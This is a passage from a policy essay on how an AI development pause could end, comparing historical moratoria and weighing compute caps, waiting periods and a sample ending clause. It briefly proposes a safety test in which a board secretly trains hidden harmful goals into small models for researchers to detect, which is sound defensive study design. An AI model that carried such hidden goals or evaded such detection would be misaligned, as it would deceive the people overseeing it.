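Another reply to Barnett was that people and governments would give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule to preserve it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an attack on the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, describes other pressures against stopping AI research: investors who expect enormous profits, armed forces that want AI for drones and cybersecurity, and leaders who won't risk falling behind a rival. The essay concludes that no petition could stop the research in the West. The same interests would presumably press for an early end to any pause that a government did impose.

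Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if leaders suspected another country of building superintelligence in secret, they might consider ending the agreement and building it themselves. If they did, the halt would end with none of the safety conditions met.

A long pause is unlikely to last if there is even a modest chance each year that governments lift it early. If there is a 10% chance each year that they give in, the chance that the pause lasts 20 years is only 12%. For a better-than-even chance of lasting 20 years, the annual chance has to stay below 3.4%. Anyone who thinks the safety work will take decades should therefore take the risk of early lifting seriously, even if Barnett is right that some pauses become permanent.

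The pressure to lift a pause also varies with the technology. Hardly anyone stood to profit from human cloning or nuclear tests, so bans on them faced little commercial opposition. Because AI is already a large industry, those bans are a poor guide to how long an AI pause would last.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared, for example, that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses. The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

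The biologists did not formally appoint anyone to judge whether their pause could end. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed by a large majority that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976, 23 months after the original appeal.

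Because the condition contained an "or", agreement on laboratory precautions was enough to meet it, even though scientists still disagreed about the size of the hazard. The people deciding also wanted to do the experiments themselves, which gave them a strong reason to find an acceptable set of rules.

Those rules still apply half a century after the halt ended, though NIH relaxed them as researchers gained experience. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

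### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might cause a pandemic. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, two groups gave the H5N1 bird flu virus the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. The researchers originally announced a 60-day pause.

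On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government began a broader halt, stopping new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The government would declare the halt over once a "robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new policy. An advisory board would draft recommendations and the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them, but neither could decide whether funding resumed. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Privately funded work could continue, though officials asked those researchers to stop voluntarily.

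The government allowed six months for the advice and three more for the policy. The board finished in June 2016, after about 20 months and a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. Officials took another 18 months to complete the policy. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the halt ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing proposals one by one. It lasted 38 months, more than four times as long as planned.

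Officials met the condition by adopting a policy and did not have to show that the research had become safe. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see evidence that the framework worked before officials ended the halt, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the framework a small step forward. Scientists had to show that no safer experiment could answer their question equally well, and Lipsitch pointed out that a narrow enough question would always pass this test. For example, only a dangerous experiment could establish with certainty whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets.

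If a pause ends only when AI researchers have shown that they can control a superintelligence, they might need to build one to produce the evidence.

### The suspension ordered in 2025

President Trump ordered a new halt on 5 May 2025, the day before a 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials completed a replacement policy, which was due within 120 days.

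The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The order had set only a minimum length for the suspension, and the new policy keeps the suspension in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up a review system. One passage gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180. Counted from 20 July, those periods end on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027.

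NIH promised in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspension would end as soon as the guidance and the review system existed. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed the affected projects as paused in late November. By early December the suspension had lasted 19 months.

Even when the suspension ends, research that meets the policy's definition of dangerous research will remain barred from federal funding. This ban has no expiry date, although the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. A new independent board will review projects that might produce a more dangerous pathogen to make sure they stay outside the definition. The policy is also broader than the 2014 pause. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy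 replaces a limited list of pathogens with a test based on the possible consequences of the research.

Barnett listed gain-of-function research among the halts that soon ended. Three years after his essay, a second halt on much the same work had partly become a ban.

### Commercial whaling since 1982

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments set up under a 1946 treaty, voted in 1982 to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Its members promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and to consider setting other limits. Changing the limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

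The commission's scientists devised a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering a stock. When the commission put off adopting it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. Members accepted the method the following year but wouldn't use it until they had agreed on inspection and enforcement, and those talks reached an impasse in 2006.

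By then many members opposed commercial whaling on principle, so evidence of healthy stocks could not change their votes. In 2006 the commission passed, by 33 votes to 32, a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. In 2018 it voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal for resuming commercial whaling. The moratorium has been in force for about 40 years.

The moratorium on commercial whaling hasn't stopped every country. Norway was exempt because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed its own commercial hunt the next day. A country that gave up hope of changing an AI treaty could also leave, with far more serious consequences for the others.

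### Whether the wording or the voting rule mattered more

| Halt | Condition | Judge | Voting rule | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists, then NIH | No formal rule | 23 months | Resumed under guidelines |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Adoption of a new policy | US government | None | 38 months | Resumed with case-by-case review |
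| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | At least a new policy, later also guidance and a review system | US government | None | 19 months so far | Some work to resume after review, some banned from funding |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | None; a review due by 1990 | Member governments | Three-quarters | About 40 years | Still banned |

The two gain-of-function halts are the best evidence that the wording of the end condition wasn't decisive. Both tied the restart to a new policy, and in both cases the executive could decide without a vote. The 2017 policy allowed funding for the most dangerous work after review, while the 2026 policy prohibited it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against such research, attributes the change to new leadership at NIH. In *Headwinds and harm*, he also describes continuing opposition from researchers, so a future administration may well reverse the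 policy again.

The voting rule had a large effect in the whaling case. Under a simple-majority rule, whaling could have reopened in 2006 if every government had voted as it did on the declaration, though some might have voted differently on a binding measure. The default also mattered. In 2018, 60% of those voting opposed Japan's proposal, which was more than enough to keep a ban that continued by default but would not have been enough to renew an expiring ban if renewal had also required three-quarters of the vote.

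The 1982 text did not oblige the commission to act on any scientific finding, so better wording could have helped the whalers. If the text had set new catch limits automatically once members adopted a method for calculating them, whaling might have resumed in 1994. But opponents would have foreseen this and could have refused to adopt the method.

Whether a pause was lifted seems to have depended most on what the people deciding wanted, then on the voting rule, and least on the wording. Biologists and their funders wanted to resume research in the 1970s and in 2017, and had the power to do it. Many governments in the whaling commission did not want whaling to resume, and the three-quarters rule let a minority of members block it.

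These cases are too few to support a firm rule. Of the four older halts, counting the H5N1 pause, three ended. Even for a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of lifting anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and this sample is not random. People remember these moratoria because they were controversial, and Barnett chose his examples to illustrate an argument. Three of the four concern biological research, much of it funded by one American agency. None of them held back an industry as valuable as AI or a technology that a rival state thought could decide a war.

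### A test of whether a pause can end

A drafter can still use the cases to check whether a conditional pause could realistically end. The pause's text should specify who judges whether the condition is met, fund a programme to meet it, require a vote that supporters of a restart could win, and define what result would count as success.

The judge should have the authority to lift the pause, but shouldn't be able to meet the condition just by issuing a document. In 2014 the government could meet the condition that way, so the pause was likely to end, but the public could learn little about safety from its ending. The judge also needs to be willing to accept either answer. Before choosing a judge, a drafter could ask each candidate what evidence would persuade them to lift the pause and what would persuade them to keep it.

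The programme needs money, staff and permission to do the relevant work. If a pause bans training new models but can end only after years of successful research on new models, the ban would prevent the condition from being met. Funding should last as long as the work is likely to take. Every biological halt that had a timetable overran it, so a budget based on the planned length would probably run out before the work was finished.

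To judge whether a vote to lift a pause can be won, a drafter should count the members who would never vote yes. If they hold 30 of 100 seats, a three-quarters rule makes lifting the pause impossible. A 60-vote rule would require support from 86% of the other members, and a simple-majority rule would require 73%.

The stated result has to be something researchers could achieve during the pause. For example, one team could secretly train harmful goals into half of 200 small models, and independent teams could try to identify them. Success might mean finding at least 95 of the 100 harmful models while wrongly flagging no more than five of the harmless ones. Everyone would know whether the teams had passed, although passing would not prove that the same methods worked on a superintelligence.

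Applied to the 2014 funding pause, the whaling moratorium and the 2025 Statement, the test gives very different results.

| Requirement | Funding pause, 2014 | Whaling moratorium | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named judge | US government | Whaling commission | None |
| Programme to meet the condition | Advisory board, conferences and a risk assessment | Scientific committee's research | None |
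| Vote that can be won | No vote needed | Three-quarters, while supporters of whaling have reached only about half | None specified |
| Stated result | A new policy | None | Consensus and public support, with no thresholds |

The Statement meets none of the four requirements. Its condition may still be possible to meet, and a short public appeal can reasonably leave details to legislators. But legislators who copied its wording into law would create a ban of unknown length.

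They could improve it by naming a scientific panel, paying for independent research and choosing a result like the one above. The legislature could then lift the prohibition by an ordinary majority once the panel confirmed that researchers had achieved that result. Some signatories would probably object. Those who hope to see superintelligence built safely might accept a demanding but achievable test, but those who share Stephen Fry's view might reject any test that researchers could pass. Both groups can sign the present wording because it doesn't require them to settle this disagreement.

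## Combining dates, conditions and a gradual restart

A pause can end too early if it has only an expiry date, or never end if it has only an end condition. Drafters can reduce both risks by requiring a decision by a set date, using evidence to guide it, and capping compute to limit the harm if the decision is wrong.

### Matching the reviews to the default

The right number of reviews depends on whether a pause ends or continues by default. If it ends by default, its supporters have to win every review to keep it, whereas if it continues, its opponents have to win only one to lift it, though they may wait a long time for that win.

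Suppose safety evidence becomes adequate at month 48, reviews begin at month 24, and the panel has a 50% chance of deadlock at each review.

| Default | Reviews every 12 months | Reviews every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless renewed | 75% chance of restarting too early | 94% chance of restarting too early |
| Continue unless lifted | Ends 12 months late on average | Ends 6 months late on average |

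If a pause ends unless it is renewed, drafters should space the reviews widely, because each one is another chance for the pause to end by accident. Frequent reviews are better for a pause that continues by default, since they give more chances to end it on time.

The table treats each review as independent of the last, but a panel that deadlocks in January will probably deadlock again in July for the same reasons. Continuation by default is therefore riskier than the table shows, and lapse is somewhat less risky, because a panel that managed to renew the pause once can probably do so again.

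The default can also change over time. The pause could continue through a deadlock in the early years, when there will probably be little evidence of safety. After a stated date, it would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. Drafters would have to guess how long safety research will take, and the default would change much earlier under Amodei's year or two than under Lifland's many years. A wrong guess would do less harm if a lapse led to a limited restart instead of an unrestricted one.

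### A compute cap that rises after the restart

If a stock of compute doubles every six months, it will be 16 times its original size after a 24-month pause. A cap can stop companies from using all of it for development at once.

Suppose a company used 1 unit of compute for development when the pause began, and the amount it could use grows in proportion to its stock of compute. At the restart, it could use 16 units, but the cap allows only 1. If the cap doubles every three months, it reaches 16 units after a year, when the company could otherwise use 64. After two years, both amounts are 256 units, and the cap no longer restricts the company. If the cap doubles every four months, it catches up only after four years.

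For a pause of P months, a stock that doubles every s months and a cap that doubles every d months, the cap stops binding after

P × d / (s − d) months.

| Cap doubles every | Cap binds for, if the stock doubles every 6 months | Cap binds for, if the stock grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 48 months | 19 months |
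| 6 months | Indefinitely | 47 months |

The schedule is very sensitive to small changes. Shortening the doubling time from four months to three would cut the transition from 48 months to 24.

A rising cap spreads the surge out but doesn't remove it. If the cap doubles every three months, development compute grows 16-fold in the first year, compared with fourfold a year before the pause. Regulators could require evidence of safety before each doubling, so that the schedule sets only the maximum speed. They could then study models trained under one cap before raising it, and would have to predict less about systems that don't yet exist.

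A similar proposal, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. It recommends a hard cap on the compute a company uses for research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on each training run to make evasion harder. The tax would give a company a reason to use less than its full allowance. Regulators would adjust all three measures as evidence emerged. The essay describes six-month pauses on training runs as unattractive by themselves, and argues that a slowdown should give people more time at the levels of capability where work to reduce risk is most effective.

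### Gan's replay rule

A cap that doubles exactly as fast as the compute stock never stops binding. Gan expresses an equivalent rule as a share of compute. In his scenario, a laboratory uses half its compute for capability research before a pause. After 12 months its stock has quadrupled, so one eighth of the new stock equals half the old one. If regulators cap the share at one eighth, the laboratory can follow its original path exactly 12 months late, without a surge.

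The right share depends on the length of the pause and the growth of the stock.

| Length of pause | Share if the stock doubles every 6 months | Share if the stock grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.5% | 20% |
| 24 months | 3.1% | 8% |
| 60 months | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A statute should therefore specify the calculation rather than a fixed percentage. If drafters set the share at one eighth and the stock grew only 2.5 times during the year, companies would have less than two-thirds of the development compute they had before the pause. Gan's rule also makes no allowance for better methods that researchers discover during the pause. If methods became twice as efficient during a 12-month pause, regulators would have to halve the share to 6.25% to hold effective compute at its old level.

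Removing the surge doesn't always lower the risk. In Gan's example of a 12-month pause without any safety learning, the fast restart left a 70.3% risk of catastrophe, while his equations give 75.7% under the replay rule. But the replay rule is safer if the danger of each advance rises with the square of speed.

The replay rule looks better if safety research works, because a slower restart gives researchers more months to learn. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability compute into safety research. The risk falls to 15% if the laboratory then follows the replay rule, and to 20% if it instead returns to using half its compute for capability research, though the pause in the second case also starts six weeks later.

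The replay rule also frees a lot of compute. If all of it goes to safety after a year of safety research, as in the policy that leaves customers without service for 30 months, the remaining risk in Gan's scenario is 2%. The risk is 8% in a version that restores some service sooner, where the laboratory spends 7.5 months on safety and then divides its compute between capability research (21%), safety research (40%) and customers (39%). Both risk figures depend on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is.

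### What inspectors would have to observe

To enforce a cap on development compute, inspectors need to know how many chips a company has, what each group of chips is doing and whether the company has described the work honestly. The total matters because a company that hides chips can stay within its declared share while breaking the cap.

Small errors in measuring compute use matter more after a long pause. Suppose a company disguises capability research on 5% of its compute as customer service. Under a 12.5% cap, this gives it 1.4 times the development compute the law allows. After a 24-month pause, when the cap is 3.1%, the same deception gives it 2.6 times the legal amount. To enforce the replay rule after a long pause, a regulator must be able to measure use to within a few percentage points.

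Inspectors can tell training from serving customers more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the second judgment by making companies publish the code and results of all work they count as safety research. A company that used its safety research compute to improve its models would then be paying for work that its competitors could also use. Auditors would see the unedited records and could approve exceptions, for instance for code that would reveal a model's design. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which makes the experiments less relevant to the models that matter.

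All of this depends on evaluators and inspectors having access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, but Mowshowitz reports that companies are not granting it in full, partly to protect trade secrets. A law would have to make access compulsory. The AI Futures Project expects inspections between countries to require hardware as well, such as devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic.

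### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A government can also replace a pause with lasting limits. The AI Futures Project treats a pause as a stopgap until such limits are ready. Under its proposal, companies would then have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise once auditors have worked out the publication rules.

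These shares do not account for chips that accumulate during a pause. If companies use half their compute for development before a pause, as Gan assumes, 5% of the stock would equal 40% of their old development compute after 12 months and 160% after 24 months. A 5% limit would then let companies restart with more development compute than they had before the pause, so the limit would have to be lower after a long pause.

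Fixed shares make the pace of development more predictable than its safety. If safety research is less productive than expected, models still arrive on schedule, but with more risk. Under a ceiling on risk, less productive research delays development instead. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if half as productive and 52 months if a quarter as productive.

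Gan also compared several limits under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, retuning the limits each time. Minimum shares cut the risk of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause devoted to safety research cut it by 21 to 68. The risk ceiling cut it by 74 points in its best case but raised it by 24 in its worst. Rules that move compute into safety research early seem more dependable when nobody knows how that research will go.

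The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a limit that applies only when needed. Policymakers would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to move resources to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. After a pause, such a limit could slow development again without a new law.

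### The 60 to 90 day waiting period

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to using a new model to build the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies could still use the new model for safety work and sell it during the wait. The public might therefore gain access before a company's own capability researchers did.

Lifland estimated that the rule would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by up to five. The delay is modest because companies would keep doing research with their older models while they wait. It could be even shorter, since his estimate covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps.

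The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Lifland predicted that this would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. He supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then cause a delay of at most 12 weeks, and only if all progress stopped during them.

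The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months instead. Such a rule would have little effect unless new models greatly sped up research, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The rule also concentrates the delay at high levels of capability, which is harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer with the most dangerous models. Gan finds that in that case a 21-month version, long enough to delay development by a year, would raise the risk by 16.8 points.

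A waiting period wouldn't prevent a surge on the day a pause ended. Companies could use all the chips they had accumulated for their first training run, and would only have to wait before using the resulting model for research. A waiting period would work better alongside a compute cap than in place of one.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a possible system of checkpoints, in which a model that reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. Regulators would control capability itself, so better methods couldn't weaken the limit. But Amodei proposes no specific thresholds and leaves an agency to set them.

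### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a cap that regulators adjust as they learn. In the model, a company can learn about a technology by expanding it, which is irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public does.

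Suppose a new system brings the public a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 4 if it isn't. The public should want it only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 80%, or more if better evidence is coming. A company that bears half the loss would go ahead above 67%. If the regulator estimates the chance at 70%, a cap stops the company. If new evidence raises that estimate to 90%, the regulator can raise the cap. If the company privately discovers a fault that lowers its own estimate to 60%, it will hold back voluntarily, as the public would want.

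Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best cap of this kind gives the public the strongest worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ within the limits of the model. The cap at each date is the level the regulator would choose, given what it knows by then, if it controlled the technology itself. A pause is a period in which that level doesn't rise.

They also show that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that provides the same guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. That matters for a pause because companies prepare differently if they expect regulators to break their word. But the proof assumes that the regulator keeps pursuing the public interest, so the rule offers no protection against a new government with other aims or officials who give in to lobbyists. The model also has only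 one company and no foreign rival. Its cap applies to the level of the technology, which is harder for regulators to measure than compute, and the paper gives no schedule for raising the cap.

### A sample ending clause

The sample below would end the hypothetical pause that began on 1 January 2027. Its numbers are illustrative, and its safety test comes from the earlier example of hidden harmful goals.

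1. No company may develop more capable frontier models before 1 January 2029.
2. In October 2028, and every six months after that, an independent Testing Board secretly trains 100 of 200 small models to pursue harmful goals. Researchers pass the test if they find at least 95 of these models and wrongly flag no more than five others.
3. Development may restart 30 days after researchers pass, but not before 1 January 2029. Until they pass, the pause continues.
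4. At the restart, each company may use as much compute for development as it did in the month before lawmakers published this bill. The limit doubles every four months. The Board lowers it once a year to offset better methods.
5. If a company blocks inspectors or its models cause serious harm, its limit stops rising until the Board finds that it has fixed the problem.
6. If researchers haven't passed by 31 December 2030, development may restart anyway, but the limit doubles only every six months. Lawmakers may vote to extend the pause instead, for one year at a time.

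Under the clause, the pause continues by default for up to four years, after which the default becomes a slow restart. During those four years, a test that is too hard could prolong the pause. After that, the restart could go ahead without adequate evidence, though at a limited speed.

A gradual restart makes stockpiling chips during a pause less urgent, though still worthwhile. A company that buys 16 times as many chips can use no more of them for development on the first day of the restart than it used before the pause. But the advantage of having more chips returns quickly. A company that bought none and had used half its chips for development would need all of them after four months, and would then have to wait for new data centres. Data, staff and methods become more valuable, because companies can compete on them while compute is limited. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to build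 these up by banning the use of training data that companies generated during the pause.

Each company's starting limit is based on a month before the bill's publication, so that companies can't raise it by rushing to expand. This would still favour companies that were already large. A new company would have a limit of zero unless lawmakers gave it a minimum allowance, and large companies might then set up new companies to collect more allowances.

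**Lobbying.** No vote is needed before the end of 2030, so lobbyists would focus on who sits on the Board and how it designs the test. They could also ask lawmakers to change the doubling time. When the default switches, supporters of the pause would have to win a vote, as they would under a sunset clause. That vote would matter less than one under a bare expiry date, because the restart would be gradual.

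**Overhang.** If development restarts in January 2029, it will be about four years before the limit lets companies use their whole stock of chips, at the assumed growth rate. But a company or government that broke the limit could use all of the chips at once. If the pause lasts until the end of 2030, the stock will be 256 times its original size. The clause therefore needs a separate limit on new chips or a credible threat to destroy them. The Board's yearly adjustment for better methods would also be contentious, because estimates of how fast methods improve are so uncertain.

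Officials can't make the pause permanent by failing to act, because only a vote can extend it beyond 2030. They could still prolong restrictions by applying clause 5 to minor incidents. If the limit doubles no faster than the stock, it will always constrain compute use, so critics could fairly call clause 6 a permanent restriction. Supporters of a long halt would object that clause 6 allows a restart without evidence of safety.

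Even if researchers pass the test, they will not have answered the main safety question, because the test covers only small models. The clause also does not address foreign competition. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* (2026) puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and argues that limits on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. But the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped completely, so if the United States alone paused for 24 months, it would probably lose its lead before the first restart date. A treaty could solve that problem, but the two governments would have to agree on the Board's members and on who inspects the data centres.
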